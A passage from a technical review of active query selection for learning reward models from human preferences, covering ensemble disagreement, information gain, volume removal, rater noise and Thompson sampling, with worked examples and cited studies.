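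Some learners leave out $w$ because it depends on the current estimate of the weights, so they would have to recalculate the whole sum whenever that estimate changes. Without $w$, each new answer just adds one term. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving it out. A learner that then scores pairs by $v$ alone favors pairs with uncertain reward differences, even when every plausible difference is large enough to make the answer predictable.

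### Why the members of an ensemble disagree

All of these scores treat the ensemble as a set of samples from the posterior. Its members should agree where the raters' answers leave little uncertainty and differ elsewhere. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. The networks are trained on the same answers and often share embeddings, so they may agree even about responses unlike any that a rater has compared.

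Dwaracherla and colleagues start each network from different random weights and add a penalty for moving away from them. The starting weights act as a sample from the prior, the learner's beliefs before any answers. The penalty weakens as answers accumulate, as a prior's influence does. They also tuned a setting for how much the networks differ, choosing the value that gave each selection rule its best performance. The amount of disagreement was therefore partly a design choice, not a direct measurement of what the learner didn't know.

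Asghari and colleagues use randomized prior networks. Each ensemble member adds the outputs of two networks, a fixed one with random weights and a trainable one. Training adjusts only the trainable network, which learns to correct the fixed one wherever there are answers to learn from. Suppose the fixed networks of two members give a response rewards of 3 and −2. If many answers indicate that its reward should be about 1, the trainable networks learn corrections of about −2 and +3, and the members agree. For an unfamiliar type of response, there are no answers to learn corrections from, so the original disagreement remains.

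Both teams describe their ensembles as epistemic neural networks, which take an extra input called an epistemic index. Each value of the index produces a different reward function, so drawing the index at random is like drawing a reward function from the posterior. In an ensemble, the index is the number of the member to use. Other designs feed the index into a single network, and Dwaracherla and colleagues expect some of these to give better uncertainty estimates for the same computation.

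Ten ensemble members may be too few for the variance rule, even if they are enough for Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that improvements levelled off at about ten members, but they tested this with double Thompson sampling, which needs only a couple of random draws at a time. The variance rule estimates a variance for every pair and picks the pair with the highest. If predictions are roughly normally distributed, a variance estimated from ten members has a standard error of almost half the true variance, compared with 14% for 100 members. The highest of 4,950 such estimates will often belong to a pair whose variance looks high by luck.

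### Testing uncertainty with several answers at once

A reward model's accuracy on single queries is weak evidence of its epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier example, the rater compares replies in Spanish and Portuguese but reads only one of the languages. One model gives each reply a probability of 0.5 because it treats the rater's choice as a coin toss. In an ensemble, half the members give the Spanish reply a probability near 1 and the other half give it a probability near 0, so the average is also 0.5. Prediction quality is usually measured by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual answer. On a single answer, the single model and the ensemble both have a log-loss of 0.69 nats.

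If the rater answers the same question ten times and picks Spanish every time, the coin-toss model assigns that sequence a probability of 1 in 1,024, a log-loss of 6.9 nats. The ensemble assigns it a probability of almost one half, because every member that favors Spanish predicts it, so its log-loss is still about 0.69 nats. Joint log-loss, which scores predictions of several answers together, can therefore separate ignorance from choice noise.

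Queries drawn at random usually have little to do with one another, so a test would need very long sequences to reveal the difference between an ensemble's joint predictions and a single model's. Dwaracherla and colleagues instead use dyadic sampling, which draws two queries at random and builds a longer sequence by repeatedly drawing from those two. After training on 40,000 queries, their ensemble and a single reward model had similar log-loss on individual answers, but the ensemble's joint log-loss was much lower.

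They call this a sanity check, which seems fair. A single reward model cannot represent ignorance, so an ensemble can beat it without approximating the posterior well. The test also used randomly drawn queries, whereas the variance rule selects the pairs on which the ensemble disagrees most. Errors in the ensemble's uncertainty could be much larger on those pairs.

### Disagreement against random queries

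Early results with ensemble disagreement were not very encouraging. In their 2017 work on robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues chose queries by the variance of an ensemble's predictions, but some tasks went better when they chose queries at random. They called their method a crude approximation and said that a learner should ideally choose queries by their expected value of information.

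In 2022, Gleave and Irving investigated why their ensemble rules did no better than random selection on summaries. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but the disagreement among its members was only weakly related to its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model.

Results from simulated control tasks conflict. Shin and colleagues (2023) favoured ensemble disagreement over expected information gain. But in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) found that expected information gain did best overall, followed by disagreement and then predictive entropy.

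Both studies defined disagreement as the variance of the members' votes, which is $q(1-q)$ if a fraction $q$ of them favour one option, so neither tested the variance rule itself. A vote records which option a member favours but not how confident it is. This may be an advantage when the members' predicted probabilities are unreliable, and it might help to explain the conflict, but neither study tested that.

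Zhou and Biyik also propose Preference EKF, an alternative to ensembles. It first trains a network on eight answers and records how the weights move. It then finds the 200 main directions of movement and keeps a normal distribution over positions along them. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity through noisy measurements, updates this distribution after each answer. The learner can then draw any number of reward functions from the distribution without training a separate network for each. Preference EKF ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks, partly because it processed only the latest answer while the ensemble retrained on all of them.

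They compared five ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated tasks, with 60 queries per run and a simulated rater. The table shows how much choosing queries by expected information gain improved on choosing them at random. The measure is the log-likelihood of held-out answers, averaged over the run and normalised.

| How the learner represents uncertainty | Improvement over random queries | p-value |
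|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Monte Carlo sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Preference EKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active query selection helped the ensemble most and did not help dropout, although the paper's appendix also says that it helped every method. The improvement for Preference EKF was small enough to be due to chance.

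With expected information gain, Preference EKF finished 0.05 ahead of the ensemble. It gained only 0.01 from choosing queries this way, so with random queries it would still have finished about 0.04 ahead. In this test, how a method learned from answers mattered more than how it chose questions. Preference EKF used 100 sampled reward functions and the ensemble only five, but Preference EKF also finished ahead when every method used five.

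These were small networks learning from a single simulated rater. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted those labels well. The researchers attribute this to differences in the workers' preferences, which a single normal distribution can't represent.

### The starting model matters

*RewardUQ* examines uncertainty in language reward models directly, without an active learning loop. It compares four designs:

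- an ensemble of small networks on top of fixed embeddings;
- an ensemble in which each member also adjusts the language model, through a small set of added weights;
- a language model trained with DPO, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, with dropout supplying the variation;
- a single linear reward function with an approximate posterior over its weights.

The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, although the designs that needed more compute stopped at 4 billion. The main score counts a prediction as confident when the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. It rewards confident predictions that are correct and penalises those that are wrong.

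The linear model did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better after training on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The size and previous training of the language model mattered more than the choice of design. Both designs with fixed embeddings did much better when the embeddings came from a model already trained to predict preferences. With embeddings from a general-purpose language model, they did worse than the designs that adjusted the language model itself. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

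This finding is relevant to the 2024 experiment of Dwaracherla and colleagues, who put small networks on fixed embeddings from a general-purpose model. Embeddings from a reward model might have given their variance rule better uncertainty estimates, and might have helped Thompson sampling too. Asghari and colleagues come closer to what *RewardUQ* recommends, because the part of their model that produces the embeddings also learns from the answers. It's hard to say how much this contributed to their results, since *RewardUQ* did not measure whether better uncertainty scores lead to better queries.

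### Does disagreement reveal mistakes?

The most direct evidence on this comes from Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* They trained five preference models, which predict the probability of a choice without necessarily giving each response its own reward. They used a separate set of prompts for each model, which should make the five less alike than Gleave and Irving's. They then compared the average prediction with a language model's verdict on 37,614 held-out comparisons, and sorted the comparisons into ten equal groups by the variance of the five predictions.

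Accuracy fell steadily, from 92.0% in the group with the lowest variance to 59.4% in the group with the highest. Picking comparisons from the highest group finds an error 40.6% of the time, against 24.3% for picking at random. But the separation is far from clean. If you take one correct and one incorrect prediction at random, the incorrect one has the higher variance 67% of the time, where a coin toss would give 50%. (Researchers report this as an AUROC of 0.670.)

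Selecting by disagreement also misses some errors. The average prediction was wrong for 8% of the comparisons in the lowest-variance group (about 300). The variance rule would hardly ever choose these comparisons because the members agreed on them.

Part of the fall in accuracy would appear even if the ensemble's variance did not reflect what the models had failed to learn. When two responses are almost equally good, predictions tend to lie near 0.5, where small differences in reward change the probability most, so the variance tends to be higher. The verdict is also close to random, so the error rate is higher. If pairs were scored only by how close their average prediction was to 0.5, accuracy would probably also fall as the score rose.

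Near-ties can't explain everything, though. Formenti and colleagues then trained two language models to produce comparisons with high variance. One writes a response that should be hard to disagree about, and the other sees it and writes an alternative intended to maximise disagreement. They counted the comparisons that exceeded a high variance threshold and reversed the verdict of the simulated rater, which judged each one 11 times. These made up 9.6% of the models' output, compared with 4.4% before training. When they counted only cases where the rater favoured one response more than 80% of the time, the figures were 7.0% and 2.6%, so most of the errors they found were clear ones.

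Searching harder for disagreement seems to have made disagreement a weaker sign of error. Before training, 10% of the comparisons exceeded the variance threshold, and roughly 44% of those were errors. After training, about a third exceeded it, but only 29.7% of those were errors. The error rate across all comparisons also fell, from 34.3% to 19.4%. The trained models made the ensemble disagree more often, but its average prediction was often still correct.

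The variance rule also searches for disagreement, though more mildly, since it can only pick from responses the language model has already written. Error rates measured on ordinary comparisons may therefore overstate how often the pair it ranks highest exposes a mistake. A pair can also be worth asking about when the average prediction is right, if the answer would resolve a disagreement between ensemble members. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether training on answers to their high-variance comparisons makes the preference models more accurate.

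## Questions that people can answer reliably

A pair on which the reward models disagree is worth showing only if the rater can settle the disagreement. A rater who can't tell the two options apart will answer more or less at random, so the learner will gain little from the answer. Expected information gain allows for this by subtracting a term for the noise in the rater's choice from the uncertainty about the answer. Robotics researchers have shown the problems that arise when a rule omits this term, and have tested with volunteers whether including it leads to easier questions. But the learner has to calculate the noise from an assumed model of how people answer, and that model may be wrong.

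### Volume removal and identical options

Before they adopted information gain, robotics researchers often chose queries by volume removal, which Sadigh and others applied to preference learning in 2017. The rule picks the query whose answer should rule out the most reward functions. The learner weights each reward function by its current probability. When the rater answers, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability of that answer under that reward function. A query's score is the total weight the learner expects to lose.

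Let $\bar{p}$ be the average predicted probability that the rater picks $a$. That answer would remove a weight of $1-\bar{p}$, and the other answer would remove $\bar{p}$, so

$$\text{score}(a, b) = \bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) + (1-\bar{p})\bar{p} = 2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$$

The volume removal score peaks at 0.5, when $\bar{p}$ is 0.5. For pairs, volume removal therefore ranks queries in the same order as predictive entropy and has the same weakness. If the rater compares A with itself, either answer halves every weight. This removes half the total weight, the most any query can remove, but leaves the relative probabilities of the reward functions unchanged.

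Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that identical options always maximise the volume removal score, however many options the query has. (Their proof averages over the answers slightly differently from the score they compute, but the conclusion holds for both.) Bıyık later concluded that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best query tends to get stuck. A robot searches over continuous movements and usually stops at a local maximum before reaching an identical pair. A learner that scores every pair in a chatbot's candidate pool doesn't get stuck this way, so it can choose near-duplicates.

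The 2019 paper gives the example of a robot that doesn't know how fast to reach for a plate. Every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the user's favourite. Volume removal may lead the robot to ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. This question splits the possibilities in half, but nobody could tell the two speeds apart. Suppose the reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the favourite speed. Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 then has an expected information gain of about 0.007 bits, while comparing 2.5 with 7.5 has about 0.74 bits. Volume removal gives both queries a score of 0.5.

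### Adding an "about equal" button

One remedy is to let people say that they see no difference. Bıyık and colleagues use a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a third answer, "about equal", and a number $\delta$ for the smallest difference that people notice:

$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta - (r(a) - r(b))}}, \qquad P(\text{about equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(a)\,P(b)$$

With $\delta = 1$, the value used in the experiments, a rater facing two equal rewards presses the button 46% of the time. At a reward gap of 1, the button reduces the chance of picking the worse option from 27% to 12%, because many raters who would have guessed wrongly press it instead.

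The third answer also changes the volume removal score, which becomes 1 minus the sum of the squared answer probabilities. Here are both scores for three queries from the five-response example:

| Query | Volume removal | Volume removal with the button | Information gain (bits) | Information gain with the button (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C against D | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| A against B | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
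| A against itself | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

The identical pair is no longer the best possible query, but volume removal still ranks it above C against D. The button helps a rule that has no term for choice noise, but it doesn't replace that term.

### What volunteers found easier

The researchers first compared the two rules with simulated users in four settings: an abstract system of equations, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches for a target among obstacles. For each setting, they drew 100 reward functions at random and searched 500,000 possible queries at every step. They learned the reward functions faster with information gain in all four settings, with or without the button.

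Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers, in which the user chose the option with the lower reward, than volume removal did, but only slightly fewer than random queries. Two random trajectories often differ visibly, so random questions are seldom as hard as those that volume removal selects. The simulated users also answered exactly as the learner's model assumed, which favours information gain.

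The team then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 15 queries from each rule, in a random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one. To encourage consistent answers, the team first asked participants to rank the task's features, such as speed or distance from other cars. After each query, participants rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

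People found the information gain queries easier in all three tasks. They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs in the driving and tossing tasks, but the difference on the physical robot was not statistically significant. After the driving and tossing tasks, each participant saw two final trajectories, one optimised for each learned reward function, and on average participants preferred the one learned with information gain. (The team left out the arm because optimising its movements would have taken too long.)

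This is fairly good evidence that information gain improves on volume removal. It doesn't show that people find information gain's questions easier than random ones, because the volunteers never answered random questions. Nobody knows a volunteer's true reward function, so the study measured how easy the questions felt, not how often people answered them correctly.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) repeats these results and adds a method that starts from demonstrations. In simulations, the robot learned as much from one demonstration and 10 queries as from 20 to 35 queries alone, depending on the task. The researchers also tested the method with 15 people and the physical arm, using volume removal to choose the queries. Participants preferred a robot that had learned from one demonstration and 15 queries to one that had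 learned from five demonstrations, but they did not find it easier to train. Some complained that each query took about 45 seconds to generate, and one found the queries hard to understand.

More demonstrations did not always help. In the simulated reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, the robot learned more slowly after three demonstrations than after one. The extra demonstrations made it more confident in a reward function that was further from the true one, and it then had to use queries to correct the error.

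### Assuming the wrong amount of noise

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by the accuracy of its model of the person. The model's simplest error is to overstate how reliable people are. The learner then overestimates how much information queries will provide, as it does when it ignores random clicks. With a rater whose reliability is 0.2, comparing C with D yields 0.16 bits instead of 0.94.

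The learner then draws too strong a conclusion from the answer. If the rater picks C, the learner assigns a 99.3% probability to C being better, when it should assign 73%. It also stops repeating the question too soon, because it calculates that a second answer would provide only 0.04 bits, when it would provide 0.13. If the learner assumes too little reliability, it draws too weak a conclusion and wastes queries on confirming what earlier answers already support well.

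A learner that assumes raters make no mistakes gets no benefit from the choice noise term. Every reward function then predicts a definite answer, so comparing 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second appears to be worth a full bit. Hard questions score lower only to the extent that the assumed noise makes their answers less predictable.

The learner can instead treat the noise level as another unknown. In an appendix, Bıyık and colleagues keep a joint posterior over the reward function and the noise parameters, and average the information gain about the reward function over the plausible noise levels. A neural reward model can do something similar by scaling its rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the rater's reliability. Neither approach helps much if the noise depends on something the model leaves out. For example, raters may be reliable about tone but unreliable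 about legal accuracy, or click at random when tired, however large the reward gap.

### When raters disagree

Suppose half the raters strongly prefer C to D and the other half strongly prefer D to C, but the learner models them all with one reward function. If the first rater picks C and the second picks D, the two answers cancel, and the learner's estimate of the query's expected information returns to 0.94 bits. The learner treats the disagreement as uncertainty that more answers could resolve, so it may keep asking the same query.

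After 100 answers from raters who are evenly split, the counts for the two orders will typically differ by about eight by chance. Each surplus answer multiplies the odds by about 150, so the learner becomes practically certain, rather than more cautious, about an order that half the raters reject. It considers only two possibilities, and neither is true. A more flexible learner could conclude that C and D have equal rewards and treat the split as choice noise. That would stop the repeated queries, but the learner would have mistaken strong disagreement for indifference.

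The same problem can arise with one person. Bıyık describes a passenger in a self-driving car when another car cuts in front. The first time, the passenger prefers to slow down and let it in. This is frustrating, so the next time the passenger prefers to block the other car. A learner with one fixed reward function treats this change as noise. Bıyık's alternative gives each person several reward functions, one for each mood, and learns what makes the person switch between them. Each query shows an opening scene followed by two comparisons. The second comparison continues from the option chosen in the first, so the answers show how one experience affects the next choice.

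A question that divides the raters is worth its high score if the learner tracks who is answering, because the answer reveals which group a new rater belongs to. But the learner needs enough answers from each rater to tell the groups apart, and many labelling projects may not collect that many.

### Bias from the choice of questions

A learner that chooses its own questions uses its model both to pick them and to interpret the answers. If the model is wrong, the choice of questions can add to the error.

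The preference for easy questions that helped the volunteers can also make the result worse when the learner's model is wrong. Suppose a learner assumes that the reward for a chatbot's reply rises or falls steadily with its length, but doesn't know which. In fact, people like replies of about 300 words best, and the reward falls by 1 for every 100 words above or below that. Under the learner's model, a larger difference in length means a larger reward gap and a more reliable answer, so infomax picks the most extreme pair in the pool, perhaps 50 words against 1,000. The rater almost always prefers the short reply, with a reward gap of 4.5, and the learner concludes that shorter is better. If most replies are between 100 and 300 words long, that conclusion is wrong for most of them. With random pairs, which would mostly have come from that range, the learner would have learned to prefer longer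 replies there.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse this kind of error for models that predict a number. Let $f^*$ be the true function, $\bar{f}$ the best approximation that the model allows, and $\hat{f}$ the function the learner arrives at. The average squared error on the cases that matter in use is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f} - f^*)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{f} - f^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f} - \bar{f})^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{f} - f^*)(\hat{f} - \bar{f})\big]$$

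The first term is the error of the best available model, which no choice of data can change. The second is the error from learning on limited data. The third depends on whether these two errors are in the same direction. If the best model is 1 too high in some case and the learner is another 1 above that, the squared error is 4. If the learner is instead 1 below the best model, the errors cancel and the squared error is 0. Infomax selects questions to reduce uncertainty within the model, so it doesn't account for the third term.

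Tang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the total error, which grows with the largest ratio between how often a kind of case comes up in use and how often it appears in the training data. If ordinary replies are ten times rarer among the queries than in use, the bound is at least ten times what it would be with representative queries, all else being equal. More data can make up for this when the model is right, but the part of the bound that comes from a wrong model doesn't shrink with more data. The theorem assumes that training cases are independent random draws and that every case has some chance of appearing. Infomax breaks this assumption by always taking the top-scoring query, so the bound suggests a risk for infomax but doesn't reliably predict its error.

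To remedy this, they add terms to the score for how representative a query is and how likely it is to offset the model's error. In their experiments, this score did better than scores based on informativeness, representativeness or both. A simpler precaution is to choose some queries at random.

Other researchers change how the learner calculates information. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that when the model is wrong, expected information gain can favour experiments that look informative but aren't. It treats the choice as a game in which an opponent may distort the assumed answer probabilities within a fixed limit, and scores each experiment by its worst case. The limerick and the rude reply from the section on ensembles illustrate the idea. The rude reply is the better query only if raters never click at random. A learner that doesn't know whether they do, and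 chooses by worst case, would ask about the limerick, because it yields at least 0.016 nats either way, while the rude reply could yield as little as 0.010.

*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the assumed answer probabilities with a loss function, which measures how badly each hypothesis fits the data, and defines a matching version of information gain. In the paper's experiments, this method did about as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when it was wrong. It is a general method for designing experiments and may well help with preference queries too, but comparisons carry so little information that a cautious learner might need many more of them.

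### Telling people what to look at

All the remedies so far change the learner. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, also try to help the person answer. Their robot first learns from demonstrations, but people can't attend to everything at once. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright and well away from a laptop, but forget to keep it away from other people. If the robot treats that lapse as intentional, it starts with a false belief about distance from people and wastes its first queries correcting it.

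The robot sorts the task's features into those that the demonstrations covered well, those they neglected and those that don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the second, and assumes that the weights of the third are close to zero. Infomax then chooses mostly questions about the neglected features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about them. In simulation, this raised the reward of the robot's chosen trajectories by 13% on average after five queries, compared with standard infomax.

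The robot can also name the neglected feature and ask the person to focus on it. It then interprets the answer with a modified Bradley-Terry model, in which only that feature affects the choice:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_l \beta_l w_l (\phi_l(a) - \phi_l(b))}}$$

Here $\phi_l$ is the amount of feature $l$ in a trajectory, $w_l$ is its weight in the reward, and $\beta_l$ measures how much the person attends to that feature. $\beta_l$ is zero for features that the robot asks the person to ignore.

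Twelve people tested both changes in a simulated coffee task, with 10 queries for each of two neglected features. The corrected starting beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both worked best. The explanations also made the queries easier to answer and lowered the average workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale, but participants did not clearly prefer them. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked deciding how to balance the features.

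That participant had a point, because if people judge only the distance from the laptop, the robot can't learn from their answers how to weigh it against spilled coffee. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the first questions get settled, though they haven't tested this.

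Participants were also told what the robot should do, including keeping the cup upright and away from the laptop, and the robot was given the correct list of neglected features. The study therefore tested how well people could apply a known standard when the robot's diagnosis was correct. People expressing their own preferences might respond differently to being told what to focus on, and a wrong diagnosis would direct them to the wrong feature.

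### From robot clips to long texts

The mathematical results also apply to text. A rule that accounts for noise in people's choices will avoid asking them to compare near-identical replies from a chatbot's candidate pool, just as it avoids comparisons of near-identical robot movements.

The findings about ease are less certain to carry over to text. The volunteers in these studies watched short movements that differed in a few features, such as speed or distance, and a large reward gap was usually visible. In text, a large gap can be hard to see. Suppose one of two long legal summaries contains a serious error on its ninth page. A learner that estimates a reward gap of 5, but doesn't know which summary is better, will predict that the rater chooses correctly 99.3% of the time and score the question at 0.94 bits. If raters miss the error so often that they choose correctly only 60% of the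 time, the answer provides 0.03 bits. The learner would therefore rate the question as easy, although it might be among the hardest in the pool.

Raters may share a bias, such as a preference for confident or well-formatted replies. They would then answer quickly and consistently, and the learner would assign high probability to the wrong reward function. Feedback on how easy a question felt wouldn't reveal the bias. Most tests with language models don't reveal it either, because their simulated raters don't skim or get tired.

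Explanations might help more with text than with robot clips, since "check the dates in the third paragraph" could save a rater several minutes. The learner can also account for the rater's effort directly. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each query's information gain and stop asking when no remaining query's gain exceeds its penalty. In their simulations, the penalty was lower for pairs that differed mainly in one feature. For text, it could depend on reading time. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per minute, a pair that provides 0.7 bits and takes five minutes to read scores 0.2, while a pair that provides 0.5 bits and takes one minute scores 0.4. However, this favours short replies, and a learner that asks only about short replies may learn little about what makes a long one good.

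## Boltzmann selection and double Thompson sampling

Infomax first compares C with D, although neither can be the best response. Boltzmann selection and double Thompson sampling focus on responses that might be good. Boltzmann selection uses a single estimate of each reward, while double Thompson sampling also accounts for the learner's uncertainty.

### Boltzmann selection

Dwaracherla and colleagues use this version for language models:

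1. Sample $N$ responses to the prompt.
2. Estimate the reward $r_i$ of each response with a single reward model.
3. Give each response the probability $q_i$ below.
4. Draw one response with these probabilities, then draw a second from the rest.

$$q_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature is $\tau$. At a very high temperature, all the exponents are close to zero and every response is equally likely, so the learner shows a random pair. As the temperature approaches zero, the learner always compares the two responses with the highest estimates. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the temperature, so if a reward model's scores spread out during training, the choices at a fixed temperature become less and less random.

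Dwaracherla and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1,000. Low temperatures worked best, and very high ones did about as well as passive sampling. They also tried a variant that always includes the top response and draws only the second, but it was no better.

For the five responses, the natural estimates are the average rewards, which are 1.5 for A and B, 0 for E, and −3.5 for C and D. At a temperature of 0.5, the weights are $e^3 \approx 20.1$ each for A and B, 1 for E, and 0.0009 each for C and D. The first draw is E 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it is almost always A or B, and the second draw is then E 4.7% of the time. Overall, about 7% of queries include E and 93% compare A with B. C or D appears about once in 7,700 queries.

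### Why an untested response looks mediocre

Suppose the pool also contains a response G, whose reward the learner knows is exactly 0. E and G have the same estimate, so Boltzmann selection gives them the same probability. But G is certainly worse than A or B, while E has an even chance of being the best response. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) makes the same objection about an agent that chooses between actions. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) describes Boltzmann selection as undirected because it ignores what the agent doesn't know.

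With the original five responses, a learner at zero temperature would never ask about E. The average rewards of A and B stay between 1 and 2 whatever the rater answers, so A and B remain the top two. At a higher temperature, the learner asks about E, but also about C and D. E's share of queries peaks at about 44%, near a temperature of 4, where 38% of queries include C or D. The problem may be milder in practice, because each prompt brings new responses and the learner may find out about responses like E from other prompts.

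Theorists have studied this weakness in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward. They measure performance by regret, the total reward lost by not always picking the best option. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi et al., 2017) proves that Boltzmann selection has suboptimal regret under any schedule that only lowers the temperature. The learner keeps picking poor options if the temperature falls too slowly, even after it has estimated every reward correctly, and it can settle on a poor option for good if the temperature falls too fast.

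Suppose one option always pays 0.5 and another pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The second pays more on average, but there is a 40% chance that its first payment is nothing. If that happens, the learner estimates the options' values as 0.5 and 0. At a temperature of 0.05, it would then try the better option again only about once in 22,000 rounds, and even less often as the temperature fell.

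Boltzmann selection is equivalent to adding random noise to each option's estimate, drawn separately from the same Gumbel distribution, and picking the option with the highest total. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' remedy is to divide each option's noise by the square root of the number of times the learner has tried it, so that rarely tried options get more chances. A chatbot's responses are mostly new, so there are no counts to use. The spread of an ensemble's estimates could replace the counts, but a learner with an ensemble can also use Thompson sampling.

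Dwaracherla and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt for which the simulated rater prefers one response to another 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 queries, the learner using double Thompson sampling favoured the better response, though it had favoured the other at some earlier points. The learner using Boltzmann selection favoured the worse one. This is weak evidence, because the two responses were the ones the learners had ended up choosing, so each learner was bound to prefer its own.

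### Double Thompson sampling

In 1933, William Thompson proposed choosing each option with the probability that it is the best one. There is no need to calculate that probability. The learner can draw one reward function from the posterior and pick the best option under it. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, extended the idea to comparisons by drawing twice. Dwaracherla and colleagues adapted it to language models:

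1. Sample $N$ responses to the prompt.
2. Draw a reward function from the posterior, for example by picking a member of the ensemble at random.
3. Take the response with the highest reward under that function.
4. Draw another reward function and take its favourite.
5. If the two favourites are the same response, repeat step 4. After 30 failed attempts, pick the second response uniformly at random.

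Let $\pi_i$ be the posterior probability that response $i$ is the best. Leaving aside the random fallback, the probability of comparing $i$ with $j$ is

$$\pi_i\,\frac{\pi_j}{1-\pi_i} + \pi_j\,\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_j}$$

In the example, E is best under four of the eight reward functions, and A and B are each best under two. The learner therefore compares E with A in 5/12 of queries, E with B in another 5/12, and A with B in the remaining 1/6. E appears in five queries out of six. C and D never appear, and G wouldn't either.

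The table compares the rules on the first query. Regret here is the reward of the best response minus the average reward of the two responses shown.

| Rule | Queries with E | Queries with C or D | Expected information gain (bits) | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 40% | 70% | 0.41 | 3.8 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 0.5 | 7% | 0.01% | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 83% | 0% | 0.67 | 2.1 |
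| Infomax | 0% | 100% | 0.94 | 6.5 |

Boltzmann selection has the lowest regret on this query but yields even less information than random choice. If E's reward is +4, each further comparison of A with B adds 2.5 to the regret. Double Thompson sampling has slightly higher regret at first, but it soon reveals how good E is.

The random fallback in step 5 can make a confident learner go back to responses that cannot be best. Suppose the rater prefers E to A. The probability that E is best rises to 99.5%, so the learner will almost certainly pick E first. About 86% of the time, all 30 redraws will also return E, and the learner will then compare E with a random response. Half the time, that response will be C or D, neither of which can be best.

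A small ensemble behaves differently. With ten members, the learner always resorts to a random response if they all rank the same response highest, but only 4% of the time if one member ranks a different response highest. Apart from these random picks, the learner can choose only responses that at least one member ranks highest, so at most ten from a pool of 100.

Melikidze and colleagues use the same name for a rule that draws a separate score for each response, uniformly between the bounds of that response's interval, instead of drawing whole reward functions. If each interval extends one standard deviation either side of the average, E would appear in 61% of queries in our example instead of 83%. Separate draws also lose the correlation between similar responses, as interval widths do.

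### The original algorithm

Wu and Liu designed their algorithm for a fixed set of options that the learner compares over and over. It has no reward function. Instead, it keeps a separate belief about each pair:

1. For each pair, count how often each option has won. If $i$ has beaten $j$ seven times and lost three times, the posterior for the probability that $i$ wins is a Beta(8, 4) distribution, which has a mean of 0.67.
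2. Calculate a confidence interval for each win probability, and count how many others each option might still beat. Discard all options except those with the highest count.
3. Draw a win probability for every pair. From the remaining options, take the one that beats the most others in this draw.
4. Draw new probabilities of beating this first option. Take the option with the highest one, leaving out any that almost certainly beat the first option. The first option has a probability of 0.5 against itself, so the algorithm may pick it twice.

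Comparing an option with itself gives no information, but it has no regret if the option is the best one. Wu and Liu want the algorithm to end up comparing the best option with itself, but the language model version does not allow such comparisons.

The discarding in step 2 keeps the algorithm from getting stuck on the wrong option. Suppose there are ten options. The first beats each of the others with probability 0.501, and the second always beats the remaining eight. In a typical draw, the first option beats only four or five others, because its win probabilities are so close to 0.5, while the second beats at least eight. Without step 2, the algorithm could keep picking the second option for a very long time. This can't happen under the Bradley-Terry model, because if the first option beats all the others with the same probability, the others must have equal rewards, so the second could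 not always beat the rest. Even in Wu and Liu's own experiments, step 2 seldom discarded anything.

### What the guarantees cover

Wu and Liu score each option by the fraction of the others it beats, where one option beats another if it wins more than half of their comparisons. The regret of a query is the highest score minus the average score of the two options compared. In the first row of our table of reward functions, E beats all four others, A beats three and B beats two, so comparing A with B has a regret of 0.375.

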